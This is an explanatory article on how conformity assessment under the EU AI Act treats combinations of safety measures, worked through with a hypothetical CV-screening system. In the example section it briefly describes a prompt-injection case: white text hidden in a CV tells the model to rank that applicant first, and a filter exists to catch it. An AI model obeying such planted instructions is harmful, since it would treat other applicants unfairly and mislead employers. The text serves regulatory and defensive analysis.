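# How conformity assessment evaluates combinations of required safety measures in high-risk AI systems

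## High-risk AI, required safety measures and conformity assessment

The EU AI Act is a European Union regulation on the development, sale and use of artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets stricter rules for systems that pose greater risks. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places few or no duties on most systems. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs or scores exams, fall in between. A company may sell these in the Union only after showing, through a process called conformity assessment, that they meet legal requirements on risk management, accuracy, human oversight and several other matters.

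The provider is responsible for carrying out the conformity assessment. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The organisation that uses the system in its work is the deployer. Providers often combine several safeguards. For example, they may train a model to refuse certain requests, add a filter and have a person check the results. These safeguards can strengthen or weaken one another, so it matters whether the assessment tests them together or one at a time, and the text of the Act can be read in more than one way on this point.

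### What makes a system high-risk

Article 6 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, gives two ways for an AI system to be classed as high-risk. One is based on product safety law. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. The Annex I laws cover goods such as toys, watercraft, lifts and medical devices. The Commission's overview of the *AI Act* gives the example of an AI application in robot-assisted surgery.

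In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and narrowed this route somewhat. A component now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which lists products to which the high-risk requirements apply only through each sector's own rules.

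The other route depends on what people use the system for. Annex III lists uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, including remote identification and emotion recognition;
- critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water or electricity;
- education, including admissions and the marking of exams;
- employment, from recruitment to dismissal;
- essential services and benefits, including credit scoring and the triage of emergency calls;
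- law enforcement;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- the administration of justice and democratic processes.

Under Article 6(3), a system with a use on this list can still fall outside the high-risk category if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or only prepares for an assessment. The provider documents this conclusion itself and registers the system. The exception never covers a system that profiles people by automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, reliability or behaviour.

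### Conformity assessment and the CE marking

Article 3 of the Act defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15). The idea comes from the New Legislative Framework, a group of EU laws from 2008 and 2019 on the accreditation of testing bodies, the marketing of products and market surveillance. Under that framework, legislators write safety requirements in general terms, and standards organisations supply the technical detail. Before sale, the manufacturer shows that the product conforms, either alone or with an outside body, depending on the product. National authorities then monitor the market and can order unsafe products removed from it.

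The provider of a high-risk AI system affixes the CE marking, also found on toys and electrical goods in Europe, to indicate that the system conforms to the requirements. Article 48 requires the marking to be visible, legible and indelible. For a system supplied digitally, the provider uses a digital marking that customers can easily reach through the interface or a machine-readable code. If an independent organisation, known as a notified body, took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the letters. The marking covers the system as a whole, so individual measures such as a content filter or an oversight procedure do not receive their own.

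The EU added requirements for AI on top of the older product laws because AI systems bring risks of their own. The recitals of the 2026 amendment (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding text) mention bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. For a maker of medical devices, the AI requirements become part of the assessment procedure in the medical devices law, so it does not go through a separate one for AI.

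### The requirements of Articles 8 to 15

In outline, the eight articles contain the following duties:

- **Article 8, compliance:** the system must meet all the requirements, in light of its intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.
- **Article 9, risk management:** throughout the system's life the provider identifies risks, adopts measures against them and makes sure that the remaining risk is acceptable.
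- **Article 10, data governance:** the data for training, validating and testing the system must meet quality criteria, which include work to detect and correct bias.
- **Article 11, technical documentation:** the provider draws up a file that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities what they need to check it.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system automatically logs events while it runs.
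- **Article 13, transparency:** deployers receive instructions and enough information to interpret the output and use it properly.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system must perform consistently at an appropriate level and withstand errors, faults and attacks.

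Article 9 stands out among the requirements for high-risk AI systems because Article 8 obliges providers to take the Article 9 risk management system into account when complying with the others. Article 9(4) also contains the Act's only express reference to a "possible interaction" between the requirements, though the scope of that clause is debatable.

### Requirements and measures

A requirement is a legal duty, such as making a system robust. A measure is a technique or arrangement that a provider uses to meet that duty. For most of the eight articles, the Act sets the duty and lets the provider choose the measure.

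Human oversight is the exception, because the law names it. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible through features built into the system, steps identified for the deployer to carry out, or both. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 14 directs this oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has applied the other requirements.

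Articles 8 to 15, which set the requirements for high-risk systems, mention neither content filters nor safety training. A content filter is a separate component that blocks or flags harmful inputs or outputs. Safety training makes the model itself less likely to produce harmful output, for instance by teaching it to refuse. A provider may choose either or both as risk management measures under Article 9, which requires providers first to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to control what is left, and to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The provider may also choose them to meet Article 15, which gives some technical examples but not a full list. The examples include backup systems, fail-safe plans and defences against adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err). Technical solutions often come from machine learning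 research, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out, and researchers in that field need to know what the law requires.

The 2026 amendment does name refusal training and content filtering, though for a different purpose. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. If a system is not meant to produce such material but foreseeably could, the provider avoids the ban by having reasonable and adequate safeguards. A recital includes refusal training, prompt guardrails, and content classification and filtering among its examples of these safeguards. Recitals are not binding, and this one concerns only prohibited practices, so it adds no duties for high-risk systems. It does show that EU legislators were aware of these techniques by 2026.

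A high-risk system that nobody can effectively oversee breaches Article 14. The lack of a content filter is not by itself a breach, so an assessor who finds none must ask whether the risks are acceptable without one. Two providers of similar systems may therefore use quite different sets of measures, and the Act contains no list of approved combinations to compare them against.

### An example: screening job applications

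A hypothetical company sells software that employers use to sift job applications. The software runs on a general-purpose language model, which the company licenses from a larger developer. An employer enters a job description and uploads the applications. The system scores each applicant, writes a short summary of each, and ranks the whole pool. A recruiter at the employer reads the ranking and summaries and decides whom to interview.

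This system is high-risk, even though the recruiter can depart from its ranking. Annex III covers AI for recruitment and expressly includes tools that "analyse and filter job applications" and evaluate candidates. The *Employment* page of the European Commission's draft guidance describes a very similar tool, which recruiters can review and override, and classifies it as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. The Commission considers software exempt if it only sorts information from CVs into a searchable database or schedules interviews.

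The system has three safety measures:

- **Safety training.** The developer of the language model has trained it to refuse certain tasks, such as guessing an applicant's religion or marking down older candidates.
- **A content filter.** A separate component scans incoming applications for hidden instructions to the model, such as white text on a white page telling it to rank this candidate first. It also scans the summaries and removes references to characteristics like age, disability or pregnancy.
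- **A human reviewer.** The recruiter can open the original application, ignore the score and change the ranking.

As the provider, the software company would present the safety training and the filter as ways to meet Articles 9 and 15, and the reviewer as a way to meet Article 14. A different organisation controls each measure. The model developer did the safety training, the software company built the filter, and the employer supplies the reviewer, but the software company must show that the whole system conforms. Under Article 25(4), as amended in 2026, the company and its supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply.

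### What an interaction is

Two measures interact when their combined effect differs from what one would predict from each alone. Suppose, for example, that the system would unfairly reject 100 applicants without safeguards. The filter alone would prevent 50 of these rejections, and the reviewer alone would prevent 60. If the two fail independently, the reviewer should catch 60% of the 50 cases that the filter misses, leaving 20 unfair rejections. If a trial of both together leaves only 10, the measures help each other. If it leaves 35, they hinder each other, and the separate tests would have made the system look much safer than it is.

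Combining the filter with human review helps against the hidden instructions. A recruiter who reads a CV on screen will not notice white text. The filter detects it but cannot determine whether the applicant was trying to cheat or had copied a template without knowing what was in it. If the filter flags the file and the recruiter then reads the original, the recruiter can stop the manipulation and still treat the applicant fairly, which neither measure could reliably achieve alone.

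The filter on the summaries can have the opposite effect. For example, the model might give an applicant a low score because of a gap in her employment and write in the summary that she was on maternity leave. Without the filter, the recruiter would see the reason and could correct the score. The filter removes that sentence but leaves the low score unchanged, and it still passes its own test because no summary mentions pregnancy.

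A reviewer may also check material less carefully because a machine has already checked it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the Act's explicit mention of this bias. The European Commission describes a related problem in its guidance on background checks, where an employer may exclude applicants whom the system has flagged as high risk before a caseworker opens their files. Human review then exists formally, but the system's output heavily influences who advances. These cases illustrate how an interaction can arise, but they are not evidence of how often it happens or how large the effect is.

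### When the rules apply

Providers do not have to meet any of these requirements yet. The original Act set the high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, which include job screening, and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

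According to the recitals of the amending regulation, the legislators changed the date because technical standards, official guidance, national authorities and the member states' arrangements for conformity assessment were all late. In their view, keeping the old date would have raised the costs of compliance without justification. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, records that the standards missed two deadlines in 2025 and that only one had been published as of October 2026.

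The delay covers the classification rules, the requirements and providers' duties. No system has therefore yet had to pass a conformity assessment under the Act, and there are no completed assessments that show how assessors treat combined measures. For now, the evidence has to come from the legal text, emerging standards, experience with other products and experiments on the measures.

Even after the new dates, a provider may keep selling a system without an assessment if it lawfully placed the same type and model on the market before the relevant date and has not significantly changed the design. For systems intended for use by public authorities, this grace period ends on 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore still be using an unassessed screening tool in the 2030s if its maker put it on sale by 1 December 2027 and did not significantly change the design.

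## How an assessment is carried out, step by step

The company that makes the job-screening software will carry out its own conformity assessment, because Article 43 of the AI Act does not provide for an outside assessor in recruitment. Providers of some other systems, such as face recognition, may have to use an outside assessor called a notified body. In both cases, the assessor works mainly from technical documentation written by the provider, so what they learn about the combined effect of the safety measures depends largely on what the provider included.

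In the earlier maternity-leave example, the filter deletes the reason for a low score before the recruiter can see it. Some steps of an assessment could reveal this problem, but others probably would not.

### Which procedure applies

Article 43 sorts high-risk systems mainly by the reason they count as high-risk.

| Kind of system | Procedure | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including employment, education and credit scoring | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
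| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| All other high-risk biometric systems | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I | The product law's own procedure, with the AI requirements added | Depends on the product law |

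Job screening falls under point 4 of Annex III. According to the unofficial edition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, providers of systems under points 2 to 8 have no choice of procedure. The company could still pay an outside expert to review its work, but the expert's approval would have no formal standing under the article. The Commission can bring any of the systems under points 2 to 8 under Annex VII, wholly or in part, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

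A provider may assess its own biometric system if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request, and common specifications are rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. A provider that has applied them only in part, or has none to apply, must use a notified body. According to the European Parliament's research service, the only standard published by October 2026 covers quality management. Unless the missing standards are published or the Commission adopts common specifications before the rules start to apply in December 2027, all biometrics providers will need a notified body.

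The provider can normally pick any notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the biometric system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead. The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, responsibility for some third-party assessments, including those of systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission must have notified bodies carry out these assessments on its behalf.

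Makers of regulated products follow the procedure in the law for that product. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped these procedures product by product and found that they differ considerably. Some examine the product but not the manufacturer's quality management system, and others rely on quality assurance alone. The Commission's 2025 proposal for the amendment would have added a check of the quality system but removed the notified body's powers to demand data and tests. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body and wrote before the final text, warned that an assessor could then approve some products without examining the AI system itself. An assessor who looks only at an organisation is unlikely to discover that two measures undermine each other. The final version of Article 43(3) requires the quality check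 and keeps the other powers.

Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products without a third party if they apply harmonised standards to all the relevant requirements. Jacobs and colleagues give toys and certain watercraft as examples. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this option if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of Articles 8 to 15. A toymaker could therefore go on assessing its own products, but only once standards or specifications exist for all the AI requirements. If a system falls under both a product law and Annex III, the product law's procedure applies.

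### What counts as one system

An assessment covers one AI system, so it matters where that system ends. If the company could present the scoring model and the filter as separate systems, it could assess each without assessing how they work together.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat several AI systems as a single system when deciding what is high-risk, if they have a combined purpose or their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. A module that would be exempt by itself, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, would lose the exemption if the overall configuration influences key aspects of the decision. The same principle would apply to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions. The Commission wants to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting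 up a system. A commentator quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons considered this approach one of the more practically relevant points in the draft, since developers increasingly spread functions across interacting modules.

A component with a procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption and stay outside the high-risk system if it is separable and its output does not materially influence how anyone examines an individual case. In the job-screening software, a tool that only converts uploaded CVs to a common file format might qualify. The filter would not, because it determines what the recruiter reads about each applicant.

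The recruiter is a person, not a component of the AI system, but the assessment still takes the recruiter's role into account through the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission notes that the intended purpose matters for judging compliance as well as for classification. Suppose the company instructs recruiters to open the original application of everyone with a low score. The assessor then has to judge the system under that condition, and the filter's deletions do little damage if recruiters follow the instruction. If the company instead promises in its sales material that recruiters need only read the summaries, the deletions matter much more.

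The draft deals only with classification. Counting the model and the filter as one system means that one assessment has to cover both, but an assessor could still examine them separately. The European Commission plans further guidelines on the requirements themselves. None of this guidance is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), invited comments until 23 June. It is unclear whether a final version has come out, and the passage on combined systems may change.

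### Internal control

*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out the procedure the job-screening company must follow in four short points, the first of which is an introduction. The company verifies its quality management system, examines the technical documentation, and checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with that documentation.

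A quality management system is the set of written policies and procedures by which a company controls its work. Article 17 requires it to cover, among other things, design, data management, risk management, and testing before, during and after development. When the company checks these procedures, it could easily miss an interaction between safety measures. Suppose engineers test the filter before every release, and a design team watches recruiters use the ranking screen once a year. The company has testing procedures it can describe, but nobody tests the filter and the recruiters together. If the company wrote a joint trial into the procedures, staff would repeat it whenever the filter changed.

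The main step is to examine the technical documentation and assess whether the system complies with the requirements. Annex VI does not mention a new test of the system at this point. The company will have tested it during development, as Article 9 requires, and now compares the recorded results with Articles 8 to 15. If the file does not include a joint trial, the assessor has to notice the omission, and at this company the assessor may well be a colleague of the people who wrote the file.

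Practical guides tend to organise this step by article. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) covers questions such as whether a risk management system is in place and whether the provider used high-quality data sets. Bauer Group's *Self-Assessment*, an unfinished template from a single company, has a row for each article and columns for marking it as checked and conforming. Such a form has no row for the maternity-leave problem. The company could enter it as a remark under risk management or human oversight only if somebody already knew about it.

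The final check, on consistency, can reveal that a joint test is out of date. If the company ran a trial with recruiters in March and replaced the filter in June, the documentation would contain results for a combination that the company no longer sells. Comparing the documentation with the development records should reveal this. The check would miss an interaction that nobody ever tested, because it would leave no discrepancy between the two.

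If the company concludes that the system complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. It must keep the technical documentation for ten years in case authorities ask for it, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the first sale.

### What the technical documentation must contain

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation in nine points. None of them explicitly requires a test of combined measures, but several are relevant to such a test.

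Point 1 is a general description of the system. It includes the intended purpose, the instructions for use, the interface that the deployer sees, and how the system interacts with outside hardware, software or other AI systems. These interactions are technical connections, such as a link to the employer's personnel database, not cases where one safety measure changes the effect of another. A careful reader might still learn from the interface description that recruiters see the filtered summary first and have to click through to the original application.

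Point 2 covers design and development. The provider describes any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties and how it used, integrated or modified them. For the job-screening software, this means the licensed language model and what the company knows of its safety training. The provider must also explain the architecture, including how the software components "build on or feed into each other". An accurate account would show that the filter edits the summary after the model has set the score. The file would therefore have to include the cause of the maternity-leave problem, although an architecture diagram cannot show how many applicants recruiters wrongly reject because of it.

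Point 2(b) comes closest to addressing combinations. Along with the system's logic and main design choices, the provider must record its decisions about "any possible trade-off made regarding the technical solutions adopted" to comply with the requirements. This wording covers conflicts between two requirements, such as when a filter that removes personal details to prevent discrimination makes the scores harder for recruiters to interpret. It could also cover a trade-off within a single requirement, such as when a stricter scan for hidden instructions catches more manipulated CVs but also flags more genuine ones.

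In another respect the clause is quite narrow, because it applies only to decisions. If the company realised that the filter would hide useful context from recruiters and kept it anyway, it would have to record that choice in the file. If nobody noticed the problem, there was no decision to record. The clause also refers to technical solutions, so it does not clearly extend to organisational matters such as how many applications a recruiter must read in an hour. It does not require the provider to measure what is lost in a trade-off. Because it covers only trade-offs, two measures that strengthen each other would fall outside it.

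The company has a better chance of finding the problem when it assesses human oversight under point 2(e). The provider has to assess which oversight measures Article 14 makes necessary, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. For job screening, a thorough assessment would examine whether a recruiter can make sense of a low score after the filter has deleted the reason for it, which would reveal the interaction. A weaker assessment could correctly record only that recruiters can open the original file and override the ranking. Annex IV does not require the provider to observe people using the system, so this step may or may not reveal the interaction.

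Point 2(g) covers test results. The provider documents its testing procedures and data, the metrics it used for accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements, and potentially discriminatory impacts. It must include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. If the provider has tested safety measures in combination, it would therefore have to include the results, even if they were unfavourable. But point 2(g) does not specify which combinations to test.

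In the earlier numerical example, someone who read separate, accurate reports on the filter and the recruiters would expect 20 unfair rejections to remain. If the real number is 35 because the filter hides information the recruiters need, the documentation does not show it. Where the company measures discriminatory impact also matters. If it compares men and women on the final shortlist, after the recruiters have made their choices, the result includes the joint effect, although the company may not be able to tell which measure caused it. If it measures only the model's scores, neither the filter nor the recruiters affect the figure.

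Point 3 covers how people monitor and control the system, and what the system can and cannot do. It requires information on "foreseeable unintended outcomes" and on sources of discrimination and of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. This goes further than the clause on trade-offs, because an outcome can be foreseeable even if the provider did not foresee it. Anyone who knew that the filter removes mentions of pregnancy, and that the score stays the same, could probably have predicted that some mothers would lose the chance of a correction. If so, the company would have to include the problem in its file. It would be more debatable whether a subtler interaction was foreseeable, such as recruiters reading less carefully because they trust the filter.

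Under point 4, the provider explains why its performance metrics suit the system. The number of summaries that still mention pregnancy is a sensible measure of whether the filter works, but a poor measure of whether applicants are treated fairly. An assessor who examined this explanation closely could ask for a measure of the final outcome, which could reveal the interaction.

Point 5 requires a detailed description of the risk management system under Article 9. If Article 9(4), which refers to possible interaction, obliges providers to examine how their measures affect one another, they would have to report the results under this point. If it does not, the company could match each risk to a measure separately, and the interaction could stay hidden.

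Under point 7, a provider must list the harmonised standards it has applied or, if it has applied none, describe in detail the solutions it used to meet the requirements. Most of the standards are not yet available, so assessors may get a fuller account of each measure now than they will later, when a provider can refer to a standard. How much that matters will depend on what the standards require. The remaining points cover changes to the system, the declaration of conformity and monitoring after sale, and they add little about combinations of measures at the time of the assessment.

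Under the amended Article 11, small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified manner. The 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. Companies that choose it must use the Commission's form, which notified bodies must accept. The job-screening company might well qualify. The simplification concerns how a company provides the information, so the items on architecture, trade-offs and human oversight should remain. But if the form had only a small box for test results, a company would be more likely to enter one figure for each measure and leave out how the measures perform together.

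### Assessment by a notified body

The procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the assessor far more ways to find interactions between safety measures. It would apply to job-screening software only if the Commission used its power to extend the procedure to employment, but the same software can still serve as an example.

The company would apply to a single notified body and declare in writing that it had not lodged the same application with another. It would submit the technical documentation, a list of the systems covered by its quality management system, and a description of the procedures that keep that system effective. The notified body would check the quality system against Article 17 and give reasons for its decision. It could overlook a missing joint test at this stage, as the company could under internal control. But an outside assessor does not share the company's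 routines and may be quicker to ask why the filter team and the team studying recruiters never work together.

The notified body then examines the technical documentation. According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, the planned standard prEN 18285 would guide this work and specify the types of evidence needed for each requirement. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, the body also gets full access to the training, validation and test data sets, remotely if necessary. In the job-screening case, the test data might contain only summaries marked as acceptable or unacceptable, with no record of what recruiters did after reading them. The assessor could see from this that nobody had measured the joint effect, but could not tell how large it was.

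The notified body may then require further evidence or tests so that it can properly assess whether the system conforms. For instance, it could tell the company to give one group of recruiters filtered summaries and another group unfiltered ones, and to compare how often each group corrects an unfair score. The body must also carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate, but only if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests. An assessor who is content with separate results for the filter and the recruiters has no reason to go further. A trial like the one above would make the interaction between the filter and the recruiters hard to miss, but Annex VII does not oblige the assessor to ask for one.

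The notified body may access the training and trained models, including their relevant parameters, only if this is necessary to assess conformity and it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. It must give reasons for its request, and EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies. Such access would help little with the maternity-leave problem, which arises between the filter and the recruiter. It could matter more for an interaction between the filter and the safety training. To find out what the safety training contributes, an assessor might want to compare the finished model with a version from before that training, which in this example only the developer of the language model would have.

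If the system conforms, the notified body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate. The certificate identifies the provider and the system, and states the conclusions of the examination and any conditions for the certificate's validity. It would not have to mention an interaction between measures, but an assessor who had found one could set a condition, for example that recruiters see the original application next to the filtered summary. If the system does not conform, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before reapplying.

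A certificate for a system listed in Annex III lasts at most four years. During that time, the notified body periodically audits the company's quality management system and may run additional tests on the certified system, so it could still find an interaction that it missed at first. Jacobs and colleagues note that internal control includes no such surveillance, so the job-screening company's assessment before sale is a one-time check of its own work.

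## The view that the law already covers combined effects

Neither Annex VI nor Annex VII expressly requires an assessor to test safety measures together, but under both procedures the assessor checks the system against Articles 8 to 15, so a duty in any of those articles would be enough. On one reading, Article 9 already contains such a duty, because it requires providers to consider how the requirements interact, make sure that the risk left in the whole system is acceptable, and test the system before selling it. On that reading, the job-screening company breaks the law by testing its filter and its recruiters separately and never examining how they work together.

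Legal scholars have written much more about acceptable risk under Article 9 than about the clause on interaction. The case for reading that clause broadly therefore rests mostly on its wording, its drafting history and the surrounding duties.

### What the clause on interaction requires

Article 9(4), in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires risk management measures to give "due consideration" to the effects that the "combined application of the requirements" may have, including any "possible interaction". The purpose is to minimise risks more effectively while finding an "appropriate balance" in how the provider implements the measures that fulfil the requirements.

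Read literally, the text requires the measures themselves to consider the interaction, which a content filter cannot do. The duty falls on the provider (the software company in the job-screening example), because Article 16 makes providers responsible for ensuring that their systems meet the requirements. The wording may still matter, because if the measures themselves must reflect the interaction, a provider cannot comply by writing a memo about it and then shipping the same filter.

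The Act does not define "due consideration", but the phrase also appears in Article 9(5), which requires the provider to give due consideration to the knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer, and to the likely context of use. A provider could hardly do that without finding out who will use its software. By the same logic, it could hardly give due consideration to an interaction between the filter and the recruiter without finding out what the filter hides from the recruiter. The word "possible" means the duty starts before anyone has proved that an interaction exists. "Due" suggests that the effort should depend on the stakes. A short discussion among engineers may be enough if an interaction could only slow the ranking by a few seconds. An interaction that could deprive applicants of a job would call for more, but the clause leaves open how much more.

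The meaning of "appropriate balance" is clearer because the drafters explained it. The phrase comes from the Council of the EU, where member state governments negotiate legislation. In the Council's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), the French presidency wrote that some requirements may contradict one another, so providers may have to compromise. Its two examples were accuracy against robustness and data minimisation against fairness. Training a model to withstand manipulated inputs can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. A company that wants to check whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group needs data on ethnicity, which privacy law requires it to keep to a minimum.

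The clause therefore lets a provider give up some performance under one requirement to gain more under another, but not drop a requirement, because Article 8 requires compliance with all of them. In the maternity-leave case, the company could have the filter replace the deleted sentence with a neutral note that the applicant has explained the gap in her employment. The recruiter would then have a reason to question the low score without learning about the pregnancy. A company cannot strike this balance if it has never noticed the conflict, which is another reason to think the clause requires some investigation.

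### How the wording changed between 2021 and 2024

In the Commission's proposal of April 2021, the clause was in Article 9(3). Providers had to consider the effects and possible interactions of the requirements, but the clause did not yet state a purpose or mention balance. A further sentence required them to take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art.

The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) collects the member states' comments on the proposal. Denmark asked for clarification on how a provider must consider the interactions. Sweden called the provision rather vague and thought it would fit better as a recital, which would have made it non-binding. The legislators kept it in the article, which supports the view that they meant it as a duty, but they never specified a method for considering the interactions.

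The French presidency added the second part in January 2022. By November, the draft before the Council of the EU (2022) contained the clause almost exactly as it reads today, and the Council adopted this text on 6 December as its position for the negotiations with Parliament. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed different wording, which would have had providers consider interactions to mitigate risks effectively while ensuring "an appropriate and proportionate implementation of the requirements". The final law follows the Council's text. This helps the case for reading the clause broadly, because that text refers to the measures that fulfil the requirements, while Parliament's mentions only the implementation of the requirements.

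| Version | Purpose of considering interactions | Purpose of testing the system |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None given | Choose the most appropriate measures; ensure consistent performance and compliance |
| Council of the EU, November 2022 | Minimise risks more effectively and balance the measures | Ensure performance consistent with the intended purpose, and compliance |
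| European Parliament, June 2023 | Mitigate risks effectively and implement the requirements proportionately | Choose appropriate and targeted measures and weigh them against benefits; ensure consistent performance and compliance |
| Final law | Minimise risks more effectively and balance the measures | Choose the most appropriate and targeted measures; ensure consistent performance and compliance |

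The drafting history is only moderately strong evidence. The presidency's note was an early internal negotiating document, and Parliament never adopted its explanation. Both examples in the note concern conflicts between two requirements, and neither suggests that the drafters had in mind a filter that makes a human reviewer less effective. Still, the purpose they wrote into the law, minimising risks more effectively, is broader than their examples and applies equally well to measures that support each other.

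The presidency also moved the sentence on the state of the art to Article 8(1), where it applies to all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, as the Council of the EU (2022) explained in the English version of the note. The sentence still said then that the state of the art includes what is reflected in harmonised standards or common specifications. Those words were gone from the Council's text of November 2022, and they do not appear in Article 8(1) of the final law. A provider therefore cannot assume that a joint test falls outside the state of the art because no standard requires one. If specialists generally accept that safeguards need testing together, the provider has to take this into account under every requirement, including robustness and human oversight. It may be difficult to show that specialists accept this. Legal commentary on Article 9, written before the final text, expressed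 doubt that AI risk management had any generally acknowledged state of the art.

### The risk that remains in the whole system

Article 9(5) supports the view more firmly because it prescribes a result. The provider must choose measures that leave an acceptable residual risk for each hazard and for the system overall. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider applies them, and the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

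All the measures operate at once when the system is in use, so the remaining risk already includes any interaction between them. In the earlier example, multiplying the separate results predicted 20 unfair rejections out of 100, while the real figure could be 35. If the company had decided to accept no more than 25, it would approve the system based on the separate tests, even though the system exceeds that limit.

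The reference to overall residual risk also covers measures that reduce one hazard but increase another. The filter deletes mentions of pregnancy, which makes a recruiter less likely to discriminate on that ground but also makes an unfair score more likely to go uncorrected. A company that assessed each hazard separately might record the filter's effect on the first hazard and miss its effect on the second. To judge the overall risk properly, the company would have to consider both effects together, although the Act has no rule for adding up different harms.

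Early legal commentary took the two levels in Article 9(5) to mean that providers must consider risks both individually and collectively. It also described risk management as a loop in which the provider identifies and evaluates the risks, adopts measures, and evaluates the risks again. If the risks are still too high, the provider adds further measures, and if no measures are enough, it must stop developing or deploying the system. In one example from that commentary, the provider of a language model that produces toxic text first fine-tunes the model, then adds safety filters if fine-tuning is not enough, and finally informs and trains the users.

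A provider who follows this sequence evaluates the filter on a model it has already fine-tuned, so each round shows the joint effect of everything adopted so far. This would reveal many interactions even if the provider was not looking for them. However, the loop depends on the provider measuring the risk again at each round instead of estimating it. The commentary quotes the clause on interaction but does not discuss what the clause adds.

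### When a residual risk is acceptable

Portugal complained in 2021 that the proposal did not make clear what "acceptable" meant, and recommended standards and best practices to define it. The final law does not define it either. Parliament wanted the risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable and wanted providers to share their reasoning with deployers, but the final law includes neither change. The Commission's original sentence requiring providers to tell users about the residual risks was also removed from the paragraph. An employer who wants to know how many unfair rejections the screening software still produces must therefore rely on the general duty to inform deployers in Article 13.

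Legal scholars have tried to define acceptable risk in several ways. Early commentary borrowed its definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, under which a risk is acceptable if society accepts it in a given context, based on society's current values. On this view, a company's own appetite for risk does not determine what is acceptable, because the Act exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

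Later scholarship on residual harm and reasonableness relies on the safety engineering principle of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The provider keeps reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, and it should be able to explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. As technology improves, more reductions become practicable and the acceptable level of risk falls. These scholars read Article 9(4) as a rule about trade-offs. For instance, reducing bias may affect accuracy, and the provider should look for a solution that lowers the overall risk without overcorrecting on one side.

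Others apply the economics of tort law, under which a provider should add precautions as long as each one reduces expected harm by more than it costs. They note that the 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible", while Article 9(5)(a) of the final law requires this only "as far as technically feasible". They argue that the legislators gave up the stricter standard. Scholars disagree about whether a very useful system may carry a higher residual risk. Those who object point out that the Act's rules for high-risk systems deal with risks and hardly mention benefits.

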